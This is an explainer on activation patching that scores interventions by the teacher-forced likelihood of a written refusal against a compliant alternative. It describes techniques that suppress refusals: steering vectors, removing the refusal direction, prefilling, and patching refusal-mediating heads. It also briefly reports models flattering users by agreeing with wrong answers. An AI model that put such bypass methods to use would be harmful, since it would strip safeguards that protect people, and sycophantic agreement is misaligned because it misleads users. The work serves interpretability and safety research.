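# Scoring activation patching by the likelihood of a forced alternative response

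## Background: fact, foil, activation patching and forced text

Developers train chat models to answer most requests and refuse harmful ones. In a typical case from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model replied that it could not write content defaming a president or anyone else, and offered to help with something different. Why did it refuse rather than comply?

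The question is about causes inside the model, and the answer matters in practice. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal work on neural networks, starts from much the same puzzle. A model might refuse a request because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because of something superficial that tends to accompany toxic requests, such as the mention of a demographic group. The first kind of model is much more likely to keep refusing the right requests in situations nobody has tested.

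To tell such cases apart, researchers change something inside the model and measure how its behaviour changes. This is awkward to measure for a refusal, because both the refusal and the answer the model might have given instead are whole passages of text. One solution is to write out both passages, feed each to the model as though the model had produced it, and record how the internal change shifts their relative likelihood. This method draws on a philosophical account of why-questions and on activation patching, an experimental technique whose textbook examples have one-word answers.

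### Fact and foil

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. His first finding was that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. He takes his terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. The event that occurred is the *fact*. The event that did not occur, and against which the questioner wants the fact explained, is the *foil*. In the case above the refusal is the fact and compliance is the foil. (Some of the philosophers Miller reviews dissent: Van Bouwel and Weber hold that a plain "why P?", asked out of curiosity, need have no hidden foil.)

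The choice of foil determines which causes answer a why-question. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either. Lipton's example in *Making a Difference* is a famine in India. Drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Similarly, what makes a model refuse rather than comply may not explain why it refuses curtly rather than with an apology.

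Lipton himself proposes that explaining a contrast requires a cause that made the difference, meaning something in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for the one respect in which two otherwise similar instances differ. He concedes that the proposal is easy to apply only when there are two actual instances to compare, and often the foil never happened. This is much less of a problem with language models, because an experimenter can run the same model twice on nearly the same input and can feed it an answer that it never gave.

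Machine-learning researchers first used the scheme on models with few possible outputs. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) applied it to classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Ignoring all other occupations, they calculate the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil before and after an intervention, then subtract the second share from the first.

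Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to models that choose each word from tens of thousands. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually gave most of the credit to the word just before the prediction, which explains little beyond the "-ing". Naming a foil made the results more specific. "Dog" accounted for the choice of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" for the choice of "barking" over "walking". One of their measures blanks out a single input word and records how far the gap between the two outputs moves towards the foil. On sentence pairs where a known grammatical rule fixes the right word, the contrastive methods identified the relevant evidence better than the ordinary ones. These tests covered only single next words, but activation patching also measures how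 far an intervention moves the gap between two outputs.

### Next-token probabilities, teacher forcing and prefilling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

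$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Two tokens share the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b.$$

A difference of logits therefore compares only two tokens. If "Sorry" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" has a logit of 2, "Sorry" is $e^3$ (about twenty) times as likely as "Sure", regardless of the other tokens' probabilities.

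In *free generation*, the model's software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *teacher forcing*, a researcher supplies a fixed text and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A model about to open with "I cannot" still assigns some probability to "Sure", then some probability to a comma after "Sure", and so on through an entire answer it would never have written. One pass through the network computes all of these probabilities, because the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The name comes from training, where the model also receives the correct preceding text instead of its own guesses.

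Chat models receive their input in a template, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A *prefill* is text that a researcher places after the marker for the assistant's turn. The model receives the same sequence of tokens whether it generated the text or a researcher inserted it. A researcher can prefill a few words and let the model continue, or fill the turn with a complete response and only read the probabilities the model assigns to it.

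### Activation patching

Chat models of this kind are transformers, which are neural networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running vector at each position, called the *residual stream*. All these intermediate values are *activations*, and activation patching replaces some of them with values from a different run.

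*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations. This is the *donor run*.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, and at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the stored one. The run that receives the replacement is the *base run*.
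3. Compare the output with that of an untouched Colosseum run, to see how far it has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Here "Rome" is the fact, "Paris" the foil, and each is a single token. The natural score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", with the patch and without it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the largest change one would expect, the gap between the two unpatched runs:

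$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{base}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means patching this one component made the output match the donor's.

Tracking only the probability of "Paris" can miss components that lower it, because a probability already near zero has little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda compared this metric with the logit difference on GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that push against the right name. With prompts that differed by one swapped name, the probability metric flagged one of these heads and the logit difference flagged both. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends the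 logit difference in general.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs two heads together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one removes it. If either head is enough alone, the results are reversed. Real models contain backup heads that compensate when another head fails, and in one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A necessity test therefore understates the main head's importance when backup heads are present.

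The technique remains in use. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched the heads of Gemma-4-26B one at a time and found that a few accounted for essentially all of the effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that grade responses, still describes patching as the change in a target logit difference.

### Two early scores for refusal

To patch for refusal in this way, researchers needed tokens to stand for refusing and complying. Early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat used "Sorry" and "Sure". The prompts all had the form "Tell me how to make a …", with 16 harmful versions (a bomb, a virus) and 16 harmless ones (a pie, a teddy bear), and the score was

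$$\text{logit}(\text{Sorry}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sure})$$

at the last position of the prompt, where the reply is about to begin. It was high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. The experimenters then patched activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and narrowed the effect down to six attention heads. Patching those six at one position more or less made the model decline to explain how to make a pie, and doubling their contribution made the refusal explicit. Because the base run in that set-up was the harmless request, "Sorry" stood for the foil. To explain why a model refused rather than complied, one would turn the subtraction round.

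Arditi and colleagues replaced the single word with a set. For each model family they listed the tokens most likely to open a refusal, added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply, and took the log-odds of the sum:

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

For Qwen's chat models, the set held two tokens, those that open "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". For Gemma it held only the token "I", as in "I cannot", which was enough to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones on Gemma 2B. Unlike in the earlier score, the denominator contains every token outside the set, so the foil is now any response that does not open like a refusal, whether that is a helpful answer, a question back to the user or nonsense. Miller reports Lipton's argument that explaining P rather than not-P amounts to giving all the causes of P, which a definite foil is supposed to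 make unnecessary.

Arditi and colleagues called their score a proxy and used it to filter their prompts and to compare candidate directions in the residual stream quickly. For their main results, they let the models write up to 512 tokens, searched the replies for typical refusal phrases, and had a second model judge whether the content was safe.

### Where single tokens fall short

Refusals come in many wordings, and the two scores use different opening tokens to detect them. On Llama-2 chat models, the first score uses "Sorry", while Arditi and colleagues list only the token that opens "I cannot". These tokens can also open replies that aren't refusals. On Gemma 2B, "I" was among the ten most likely first tokens after harmless instructions as well. Nor does the opening show whether the rest of the reply is harmful. Arditi and colleagues show one reply that refuses at first and then supplies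 the harmful content, and others that never refuse but contain nothing harmful. How much of the behaviour an opening token captures is therefore an empirical question.

Flattery is even harder to score. When the model agrees with a wrong answer the user has stated, the score can track that answer's token, but when the user merely objects ("are you sure?"), a score based on the user's preferred answer has no token to measure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads behind the two cases and finds that only 4 of 10 are shared. Several of the heads that matter under pushback strongly encode the original, correct answer, which the paper takes as a sign that they suppress it. *Conversations* (2025) avoids the missing-token problem by using diagnostic prompts that the model completes with a single suitable token, which gives a clean logit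 difference but means the task is no longer a conversation.

Hardly any single token could distinguish verse from prose, even in principle. A poem can open with almost any word that could open a paragraph of prose, and metre and rhyme appear only over several lines.

The choice of prompts also causes problems, because patching finds components that respond to any difference between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find components that track the prompt's language and might miss those that track the landmark. Changing "bomb" to "pie" turns a refusal into a recipe but also changes the topic, so patching will pick out components that track only the object as well as those that track harm. For many behaviours, no one-word swap changes the behaviour and nothing else. Asking for verse, for example, usually means adding words,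 so the two prompts no longer line up token by token.

Finally, components that determine a one-token answer may have little effect on a longer one. *Matching Object or Relation?* reports that Gemma-4-26B's direct answers fell to chance when the three strongest heads found in the study were switched off. With those heads still off, its accuracy returned to 100% when it could reason in writing before answering. The task was matching images, which is very different from refusal, but the result clearly shows that a short-answer score can miss the computation behind a written-out response.

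This suggests comparing full responses instead of looking for a token that represents the behaviour. A researcher can write a refusal and a compliant answer, place each in the assistant's turn after the same request, and use teacher forcing to compare how probable the model makes them with and without the patch.

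## How the likelihood of two whole responses becomes a patching score

To score a patch on whole responses, a researcher needs a prompt $x$ and two written replies to it: the fact, with tokens $f_1, \dots, f_m$, and the foil, with tokens $g_1, \dots, g_n$. The lengths $m$ and $n$ usually differ, since a refusal may take a dozen tokens and a compliant answer several hundred. This difference causes much of the difficulty in defining a good score.

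### The margin and the patch effect

The product of the token probabilities that teacher forcing yields is the chance that the model would write exactly that reply if it sampled from its own distribution. For a reply of ordinary length the product is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The *sequence log-likelihood* of a reply $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

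where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the reply. The *margin* compares the two replies:

$$M = S(g) - S(f).$$

A negative margin means the fact is more likely than the foil. Because the logarithms are natural, the margin is measured in *nats*, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e$, or about 2.72.

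The *patch effect* is the change in the margin:

$$E = M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}}.$$

The measurement takes four steps.

1. Run the donor prompt and store its activations.
2. Force the fact after the base prompt, then force the foil after the same prompt, and compute $M_{\text{base}}$.
3. Force both replies again with the patch in place and compute $M_{\text{patched}}$.
4. Subtract.

If the patch covers only positions in the prompt, one donor run is enough for both replies, because activations in the prompt do not depend on what comes after it. Overwriting one of these activations can still change the probability of any word in the reply, because attention heads at every later position read from the prompt.

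A positive effect means that the patch moved the model towards the foil. The foil may still be far less likely than the fact.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two ways to patch for outputs of several tokens. Next-token patching adds up the effects at each step, assuming the model has produced the right tokens so far. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire sequences. Both use KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With two fixed texts, the distinction mostly disappears because the stepwise log-probabilities add up to the exact log-probability of the whole text. Each step still assumes the earlier tokens, though, so the foil's tenth token is scored as if the model had already written the first nine, however unlikely that is.

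### Where logits are enough and where they fail

Researchers who patch one-word answers usually subtract logits and never compute a probability. At the first token of a reply this gives the same result as the margin. Let $z_v(c)$ be the logit of token $v$ after context $c$, and let $Z(c)$ be the softmax denominator, or *normaliser*, so that $\log P(v \mid c) = z_v(c) - \log Z(c)$. Both replies start from the same context, the prompt, so their first tokens have the same normaliser, and it cancels as it does for "Sorry" and "Sure":

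$$\log P(g_1 \mid x) - \log P(f_1 \mid x) = z_{g_1}(x) - z_{f_1}(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ also cancels in the patched run, because any change the patch may make to it is the same for both replies. For one-token answers, the margin is therefore exactly the logit difference. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2 models told not to give the correct answer, describes logit differences as log-probability differences "in disguise". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise treats the logit difference between two names as the log-odds between them.

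At the second token the contexts are no longer the same. One contains the opening of the foil, the other the opening of the fact:

$$\log P(g_2 \mid x, g_1) - \log P(f_2 \mid x, f_1) = z_{g_2}(x, g_1) - z_{f_2}(x, f_1) - \bigl[\log Z(x, g_1) - \log Z(x, f_1)\bigr].$$

The bracket need not be zero, so raw logits can be badly misleading. Suppose that after "Sure" the next foil token and one rival token both have a logit of 10, while after "Sorry" the next fact token has a logit of 4 and its only serious rival has a logit of 0. Subtracting logits gives 10 − 4 = 6 in favour of the foil. But the foil token has a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.98 for the fact token, so the difference in log-probability is about 0.67 nats in favour of the fact.

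Patching makes this worse because it can add the same constant to every logit at one position, which changes no probabilities but shifts a sum of raw logits by that constant. A component that raises all logits equally after "Sure" would then look like a cause of compliance. Scores for whole replies therefore have to use log-probabilities, which include the normaliser at each position.

What if the two replies begin with the same words? Take "I will not explain that" and "I will explain that". For the tokens "I" and "will", both the contexts and the tokens are identical, so their log-probabilities are identical too, and the subtraction removes them exactly. If the replies share their first $k$ tokens,

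$$M = \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} \log P(g_t \mid x, g_{<t}) - \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} \log P(f_t \mid x, f_{<t}).$$

The contexts still match at position $k+1$, so the logit difference is valid there and is invalid only at later positions. This also holds with a patch, provided that the patch changes both runs in the same way over the shared tokens.

When the two replies share an opening, the score compares them on the condition that the model has already written that opening. A researcher therefore need not worry about how likely the opening is. However, the margin would not change even if a patch made the model very unlikely to begin with "I will".

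### A worked example

In this invented example, the fact is a refusal of four tokens, the foil is a compliant reply of six, and their first tokens differ. Patch A changes the log-probability of only the first token in each reply. Patch B leaves the log-probabilities of both first tokens unchanged, lowers that of each later token in the refusal by 0.5, and raises that of each later token in the compliant reply to −0.1.

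| Run | Fact: log-probabilities | Foil: log-probabilities | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 (total −0.5) | −8.0, −0.5, −0.4, −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 (total −10.0) | −9.5 |
| Patch A | −2.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 (total −2.5) | −4.0, −0.5, −0.4, −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 (total −6.0) | −3.5 |
| Patch B | −0.1, −0.6, −0.7, −0.6 (total −2.0) | −8.0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 (total −8.5) | −6.5 |

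Without a patch, the refusal is about 13,000 times as likely as the compliant reply. Patch A cuts this to about 33 times and Patch B to about 665 times. The patch effects are +6.0 and +3.0, so A looks twice as strong as B. Other ways of adding up the same log-probabilities give quite different answers.

| Score | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| First token only | +6.0 | 0 |
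| All tokens except the first | 0 | +3.0 |
| Average per token | +1.17 | +0.63 |

Scoring only the first token would make Patch B appear to do nothing, and leaving that token out would do the same for Patch A. The sum includes both effects, but it doesn't show whether a patch changes how the reply begins or how it continues.

Neither patch makes the model comply. Under Patch A, the opening of the refusal has a probability of $e^{-2.1}$, about 12%, and the opening of the compliant reply has a probability of $e^{-4.0}$, about 2%. The remaining 86% is on openings that belong to neither text, compared with less than 10% without the patch. The model might ask a question, refuse in other words, comply in other words or produce nonsense, and an effect of +6.0 is compatible with all of these.

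Under Patch B, the model still opens with the refusal about 90% of the time. Half of the patch's effect comes from later foil tokens, which the model would reach only after an opening it writes about once in 3,000 responses. If someone prefilled that opening, the model would continue the foil more readily than it would without the patch. The other half comes from the refusal, whose exact wording becomes less likely after the first token. The probability of the complete four-token refusal falls from 61% to 14%, which could mean that the model abandons the refusal or that it finishes it in different words.

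### Dividing by the full gap

An effect of 6 nats may be large for one pair of prompts and small for another. The usual remedy is to divide by the difference between the unpatched base and donor runs, as Zhang and Nanda do with logit differences. For whole replies, the margin takes the place of the logit difference:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{base}}}.$$

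The researcher finds $M_{\text{donor}}$ by forcing the same two replies after the donor prompt. Suppose this gives +2.5 in the worked example. The full gap is then 12.0 nats, so the *normalised restoration* is 0.5 for Patch A and 0.25 for Patch B.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used this score with teacher-forced answers. They asked two models that accept images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, to read the exact value of one bar in a bar chart. Since a number can take several tokens, they scored the complete answer. For each chart they made a second version with a different correct answer, such as by changing the bar's height by one axis tick. The base run used the altered chart and the donor run used the original, so the fact was the altered chart's value and the foil was the original value.

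In the bar-height test, patching the image positions around the changed top of the bar gave an average $R$ of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, although the body covered more than twice as many positions. Because $R$ is a ratio, it can be compared across models even if one model's log-probabilities vary over a wider range than another's.

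Niu and colleagues do not clip $R$ to the range 0 to 1. A value above 1 means that the patch pushed the margin past the donor's, and a value below 0 means that it pushed the margin away from the donor's. Reversing the subtraction inside the margin does not change $R$, since numerator and denominator both change sign, and this helps when comparing papers. For example, the formula in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) looks different but is the same ratio. That study measures how far a patch undoes the change that a learned prefix has caused in a model's answer. It does not patch the last layer, because copying the answer position there comes close to copying the output itself, and an $R$ near 1 would be weak evidence of where the model made its decision. *Test, then Route* (2026) applies the ratio to single-token answers and separately checks that the two answers together still hold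 at least 30% of the probability.

A given value of $R$ does not by itself reveal which reply is more likely after the patch. The margin crosses zero at

$$R = \frac{-M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{base}}},$$

which is 9.5/12, or about 0.79, in the worked example. If the base run had preferred the fact only weakly, a much smaller $R$ would have been enough. In another experiment, Niu and colleagues combined the bar height from one donor chart with the axis scale from another. Qwen2.5-VL reached an average $R$ of 0.80, and the intended answer outscored three fixed alternatives in 91% of cases. When both sets of activations came from the same donor chart, $R$ rose only to 0.87, but the intended answer won in 99.6% of cases. They note that this counts choices among four given answers, which is different from accuracy when the model writes freely.

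#### When the gap is small

The ratio becomes unstable when the gap between the base and donor margins is small. If a patch moves the margin by 0.3 nats and the gap is 12 nats, $R$ is 0.025. If the gap is 0.2 nats, the same movement gives $R = 1.5$. A few such pairs can dominate an average, and small numerical errors in the margins become large errors in $R$. A negative gap reverses the sign of $R$, so a patch that moves the model towards the foil scores below zero.

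*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, handles two of these problems in its code. It replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1, and it divides by the gap's absolute value so that a higher score still means movement towards the right answer on items the model gets wrong. Neither step helps when the gap is small but not zero, such as 0.2.

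Niu and colleagues avoid small gaps mainly by selecting pairs. They kept only pairs for which both models answered both charts correctly. The base run then normally favours its own answer and the donor run its own, so the two margins have opposite signs, and the gap between them can be small only if both preferences are weak. They also report that no pair had a gap below one millionth of a nat, but that threshold rules out little more than division by zero. Because of the selection, the results describe only cases the models already solve. Among pairs that changed bar height, 91% qualified, compared with only 63% of pairs that changed axis scale.

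Selecting pairs by behaviour is less reliable for refusals, because a model may refuse in its own words and still assign a low likelihood to the refusal a researcher wrote. Requiring a minimum gap between the margins would be safer. Another option is to add up the effects over all pairs and divide by the sum of the gaps, so that pairs with tiny gaps have little weight.

Reporting the effect in nats avoids the division. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, did this for questions with an unstated condition. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models answer "walk", though the car has to be there. The researchers copied an activation from a prompt that states the condition into one that leaves it implicit, then measured the gap between the right answer and the tempting one at a single position. In Qwen3-14B, the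 average gap rose from +1.40 to +7.78 nats, an effect of +6.38. In GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was −0.07.

The raw figures contain information that a ratio would remove. In Qwen3-14B, the average gap already favoured the right answer before the patch, by odds of about 4 to 1, so the large effect partly reflects greater confidence in answers that were already right. But 6.38 nats alone does not show how much of the difference between the two prompts the patch accounts for. It seems best to report both the effect in nats and $R$, with the size of the gap.

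### Summing or averaging over tokens

A sum over tokens can become very large. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained to follow instructions. It used 80 pairs of responses, each with one that human raters had preferred, and scored each pair by the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. It then copied one layer's activations from the instruction-trained model into the original and measured how this score changed. For one middle layer, the paper reports average changes of about 160 nats. Taken literally, that is a probability ratio of about $10^{69}$. The change at any one token need not be large, since a difference of 0.8 nats per token would add up to 160 nats over 200 tokens.

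The obvious alternative is to average:

$$\bar{M} = \frac{S(g)}{n} - \frac{S(f)}{m}.$$

The main argument for averaging concerns damage. Almost any intervention makes a model slightly worse at predicting text in general. Suppose that a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by the same amount $c$, in both replies. The summed margin then changes by

$$-cn + cm = -c\,(n - m),$$

which favours whichever reply is shorter. With a refusal of 10 tokens, a compliant answer of 300 tokens and a loss of only 0.02 nats per token, the effect is −5.8 nats. The patch would look like a strong cause of refusal, though it did nothing specific to refusal. The averaged margin changes by $-c + c = 0$. Chaudhury's formula makes no allowance for length, so wherever the preferred and rejected responses differ in length, part of the score could come from such a general shift.

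Averaging has costs of its own, beginning with the loss of the exact results about logits. The first tokens of the two replies now have different weights, $1/n$ and $1/m$, so their contribution to the margin is

$$\frac{z_{g_1}(x)}{n} - \frac{z_{f_1}(x)}{m} - \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right)\log Z(x).$$

The normaliser cancels only if the replies have the same length. For the same reason, a shared opening no longer cancels when the lengths differ. Its tokens count for more in the shorter reply, so a patch that changes only the probability of those tokens will appear to affect the choice between the two replies.

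The average also depends on how much text follows the decision. If six more tokens followed the foil in the worked example, all practically certain with or without the patch, Patch A's summed effect would stay at +6.0, but its averaged effect would drop from 1.17 to 0.83. In a long compliant answer, most words are predictable from the ones before, so averaging can make a decisive change in the first few tokens barely visible.

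The two methods can therefore rank patches in opposite orders. For example, one patch might raise the log-probability of every token in a 300-token foil by 0.02 nats, while another lowers the log-probability of every token in a 10-token refusal by 0.1 nats. The first patch appears six times as strong when the changes are summed (6.0 against 1.0), but the second appears five times as strong when they are averaged (0.1 against 0.02).

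The sum is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two particular texts, so it should be the default when the question is why the model produced one and not the other. The average lacks this direct interpretation but is a useful check for general damage. If a component ranks high on the sum but its effect vanishes in the average, the first thing to suspect is that the two responses differ in length.

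#### Cutting both replies to the same length

One compromise is to keep only the first $L$ tokens of each reply. Both replies then have equal weight per token, a uniform loss cancels, and the sum is $L$ times the average. The results about first tokens and shared openings again hold for both the sum and the average. In the worked example, cutting the foil to four tokens leaves Patch A's effect at +6.0 but reduces Patch B's from +3.0 to +2.7, because the cut removes two of the foil's improved tokens.

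Truncation removes much more from realistic texts. Cutting a 300-token answer to the length of a 10-token refusal removes 97% of the answer, including any harmful content, and may leave only a polite preamble. When only the first few tokens remain, the score is close to the single-token scores that whole-response scores are meant to replace.

#### Whether the end-of-turn token counts

A chat model ends its reply with a special end-of-turn token. If the score includes this token, $S(y)$ is the log-probability that the model writes $y$ and then stops. If the score omits the token, $S(y)$ is the log-probability that the reply begins with $y$.

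Suppose the fact is "I can't help with that." and the model stops there with a probability of 80%. A patch leaves the refusal intact but makes the model add a sentence about where to find support, so the probability of stopping falls to 5%. With the end token in the score, the fact loses about 2.8 nats and the patch appears to push the model towards compliance, even though the model refuses just as firmly and at greater length.

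Leaving the token out causes trouble when one reply is the beginning of the other. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the answer "55" starts with the answer "5". Without the end token,

$$S(\text{“55”}) = S(\text{“5”}) + \log P(\text{“5”} \mid x, \text{“5”}) \le S(\text{“5”}),$$

so no intervention could ever make the score prefer 55. Short answers like these need the end token. A foil that breaks off in mid-sentence should not have one, because stopping at that point is improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with refusal. If a researcher cuts one reply short, it is cleaner to omit the token from the other as well.

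### Probability or log-probability

The scores so far use log probabilities. One could instead exponentiate $S(g)$ and $S(f)$ and subtract the resulting probabilities. For single tokens, both methods have long been used, and the choice between them can change which parts of a model appear important.

Zhang and Nanda showed this in 2023 on GPT-2 XL. They gave it prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and patched MLP outputs at each token. Then they divided the total effect at the last token of the subject (here, the landmark) by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. When the base run used a different landmark, the ratio was 4.33 with probability as the measure and 1.22 with the logit difference. When the base run had random noise in place of the landmark, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. So in the noise experiment, the last subject token seemed more important than the middle ones when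 measured by probability, but less important when measured by the logit difference.

Probability also has a floor at zero, which is why it missed one of the two heads that push against the right name in Zhang and Nanda's other experiment. This problem becomes extreme for whole responses. In the worked example, the refusal starts with a probability of 0.607 and the compliant reply with 0.00005. Patch A moves the difference between these probabilities by +0.53 and Patch B by +0.47, so the two patches look nearly equal. Over 99% of each figure comes from the refusal becoming less likely. Patch A multiplies the probability of the compliant reply by about 55 and Patch B by about 4.5, but this difference almost disappears from the score, and would disappear completely with a foil of several hundred tokens. A probability difference between whole responses in practice measures how much probability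 the fact has lost, so it no longer explains a contrast.

Probabilities have advantages at a single position. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the probability difference alongside the logit difference because the former always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. The probability difference can also cover groups of tokens. For example, when any year later than a given one is correct, it adds the probabilities of all later years and subtracts those of all other years. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which patches models as they answer multiple-choice questions, also uses both measures, because probabilities help to separate a change in the answers of interest from a change across the whole vocabulary.

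The margin, like a logit difference, can be large even when both alternatives have almost no chance of appearing. Under Patch A, for example, 86% of the probability is on neither opening. The forced runs already give the probabilities of the two first tokens, so reporting them requires no extra runs.

Log-probabilities are also insensitive at the other end of the scale, where a response is almost certain. *Forbidden Facts* notes that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% is only 0.01 nats, although it takes a large change in the logits. The paper therefore prefers log-odds, the scale that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal openings, on which the same rise is about 9.2 nats. If a patch strengthens a refusal the model was already almost certain to give, the refusal's log-probability can barely rise. The margin may still change if the foil's log-probability falls, which it has plenty of room to do,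 but then almost all of the change comes from the foil.

### Reporting the two parts separately

The patch effect is the foil's gain minus the fact's gain:

$$E = \bigl[S_{\text{patched}}(g) - S_{\text{base}}(g)\bigr] - \bigl[S_{\text{patched}}(f) - S_{\text{base}}(f)\bigr].$$

Different changes can produce the same total. Patch B scores +3.0 because the foil gains 1.5 nats and the fact loses 1.5. A patch would also score +3.0 if it left the foil unchanged and lowered the fact by 3.0 nats, or if it lowered the foil by 2.0 and the fact by 5.0. In the last case both replies become less likely, and the simplest explanation is that the patch has damaged the model and reduced the likelihood of the refusal more.

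Subtracting one logit from the other removes effects that the two answers share. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names, which does not help the model choose between John and Mary. With whole responses, the margin likewise removes any effect that raises both total log-likelihoods by the same amount. But we need to see each log-likelihood separately to tell whether compliance became more likely or refusal only became less likely.

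*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports its results this way for one model, Qwen3-4B, on 160 pairs of prompts. Alongside the logit difference, it lists each answer's log-probability divided by that answer's own gap between the two unpatched runs. With its sign convention, a patch that fully reproduces the donor run scores 1 for the answer that should become more likely and −1 for the answer that should become less likely. For whole responses, the same split requires no extra runs because $S(f)$ and $S(g)$ already come from separate forced passes. However, dividing each part by its own gap means that two denominators could be close to zero instead of one. The foil may be almost equally likely after both prompts even when the fact is not, so reporting the two parts in nats is safer.

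## Where the foil text comes from

The model writes the fact when it answers the prompt, but a researcher has to get the foil text some other way. The choice of foil text affects what the score measures.

### Ways to obtain a foil

One way to get foil text is to change the prompt until the model behaves differently, and keep what it writes. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this with 50 pairs of prompts for each of three behaviours. For refusal, they wrote pairs such as "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb". For verse, both prompts asked the same question, such as "What is truth?", after an instruction to respond in prose or in verse. For flattery, the user showed the model a haiku, claimed to love it or hate it, and asked for a critique. The model always chose the most probable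 next token (*greedy decoding*), and a second model checked that the behaviour was present in one answer and absent from the other. Each answer can then serve as the foil for the other prompt. But because the foil answers a different prompt, it may differ from the fact in subject as well as behaviour.

Another way to get foil text is to keep the request and add an instruction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, needed refusals of harmless questions, which chat models normally answer. To get them, they put the sentence "Treat the following question as dangerous and refuse." in front of each question. To use such a refusal as a foil, a researcher would drop the instruction and force the refusal after the plain question. This keeps the foil on the same subject as the question, but a model that refuses on command may word its refusal differently from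 one that has recognised harm, for example by calling a question about baking dangerous.

Compliant answers to harmful requests are harder to get, because developers train models to refuse those requests however the user phrases them. Cheng and colleagues got them with a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that they added to the model's activations to induce refusal and subtracted to induce compliance. They computed it as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. *HARC* (2026), a study of safety training, gets compliant answers in a similar way, by removing the refusal direction from the activations while the model writes. The paper cautions that measurements on the resulting texts describe the responses, not the direction removed to obtain them.

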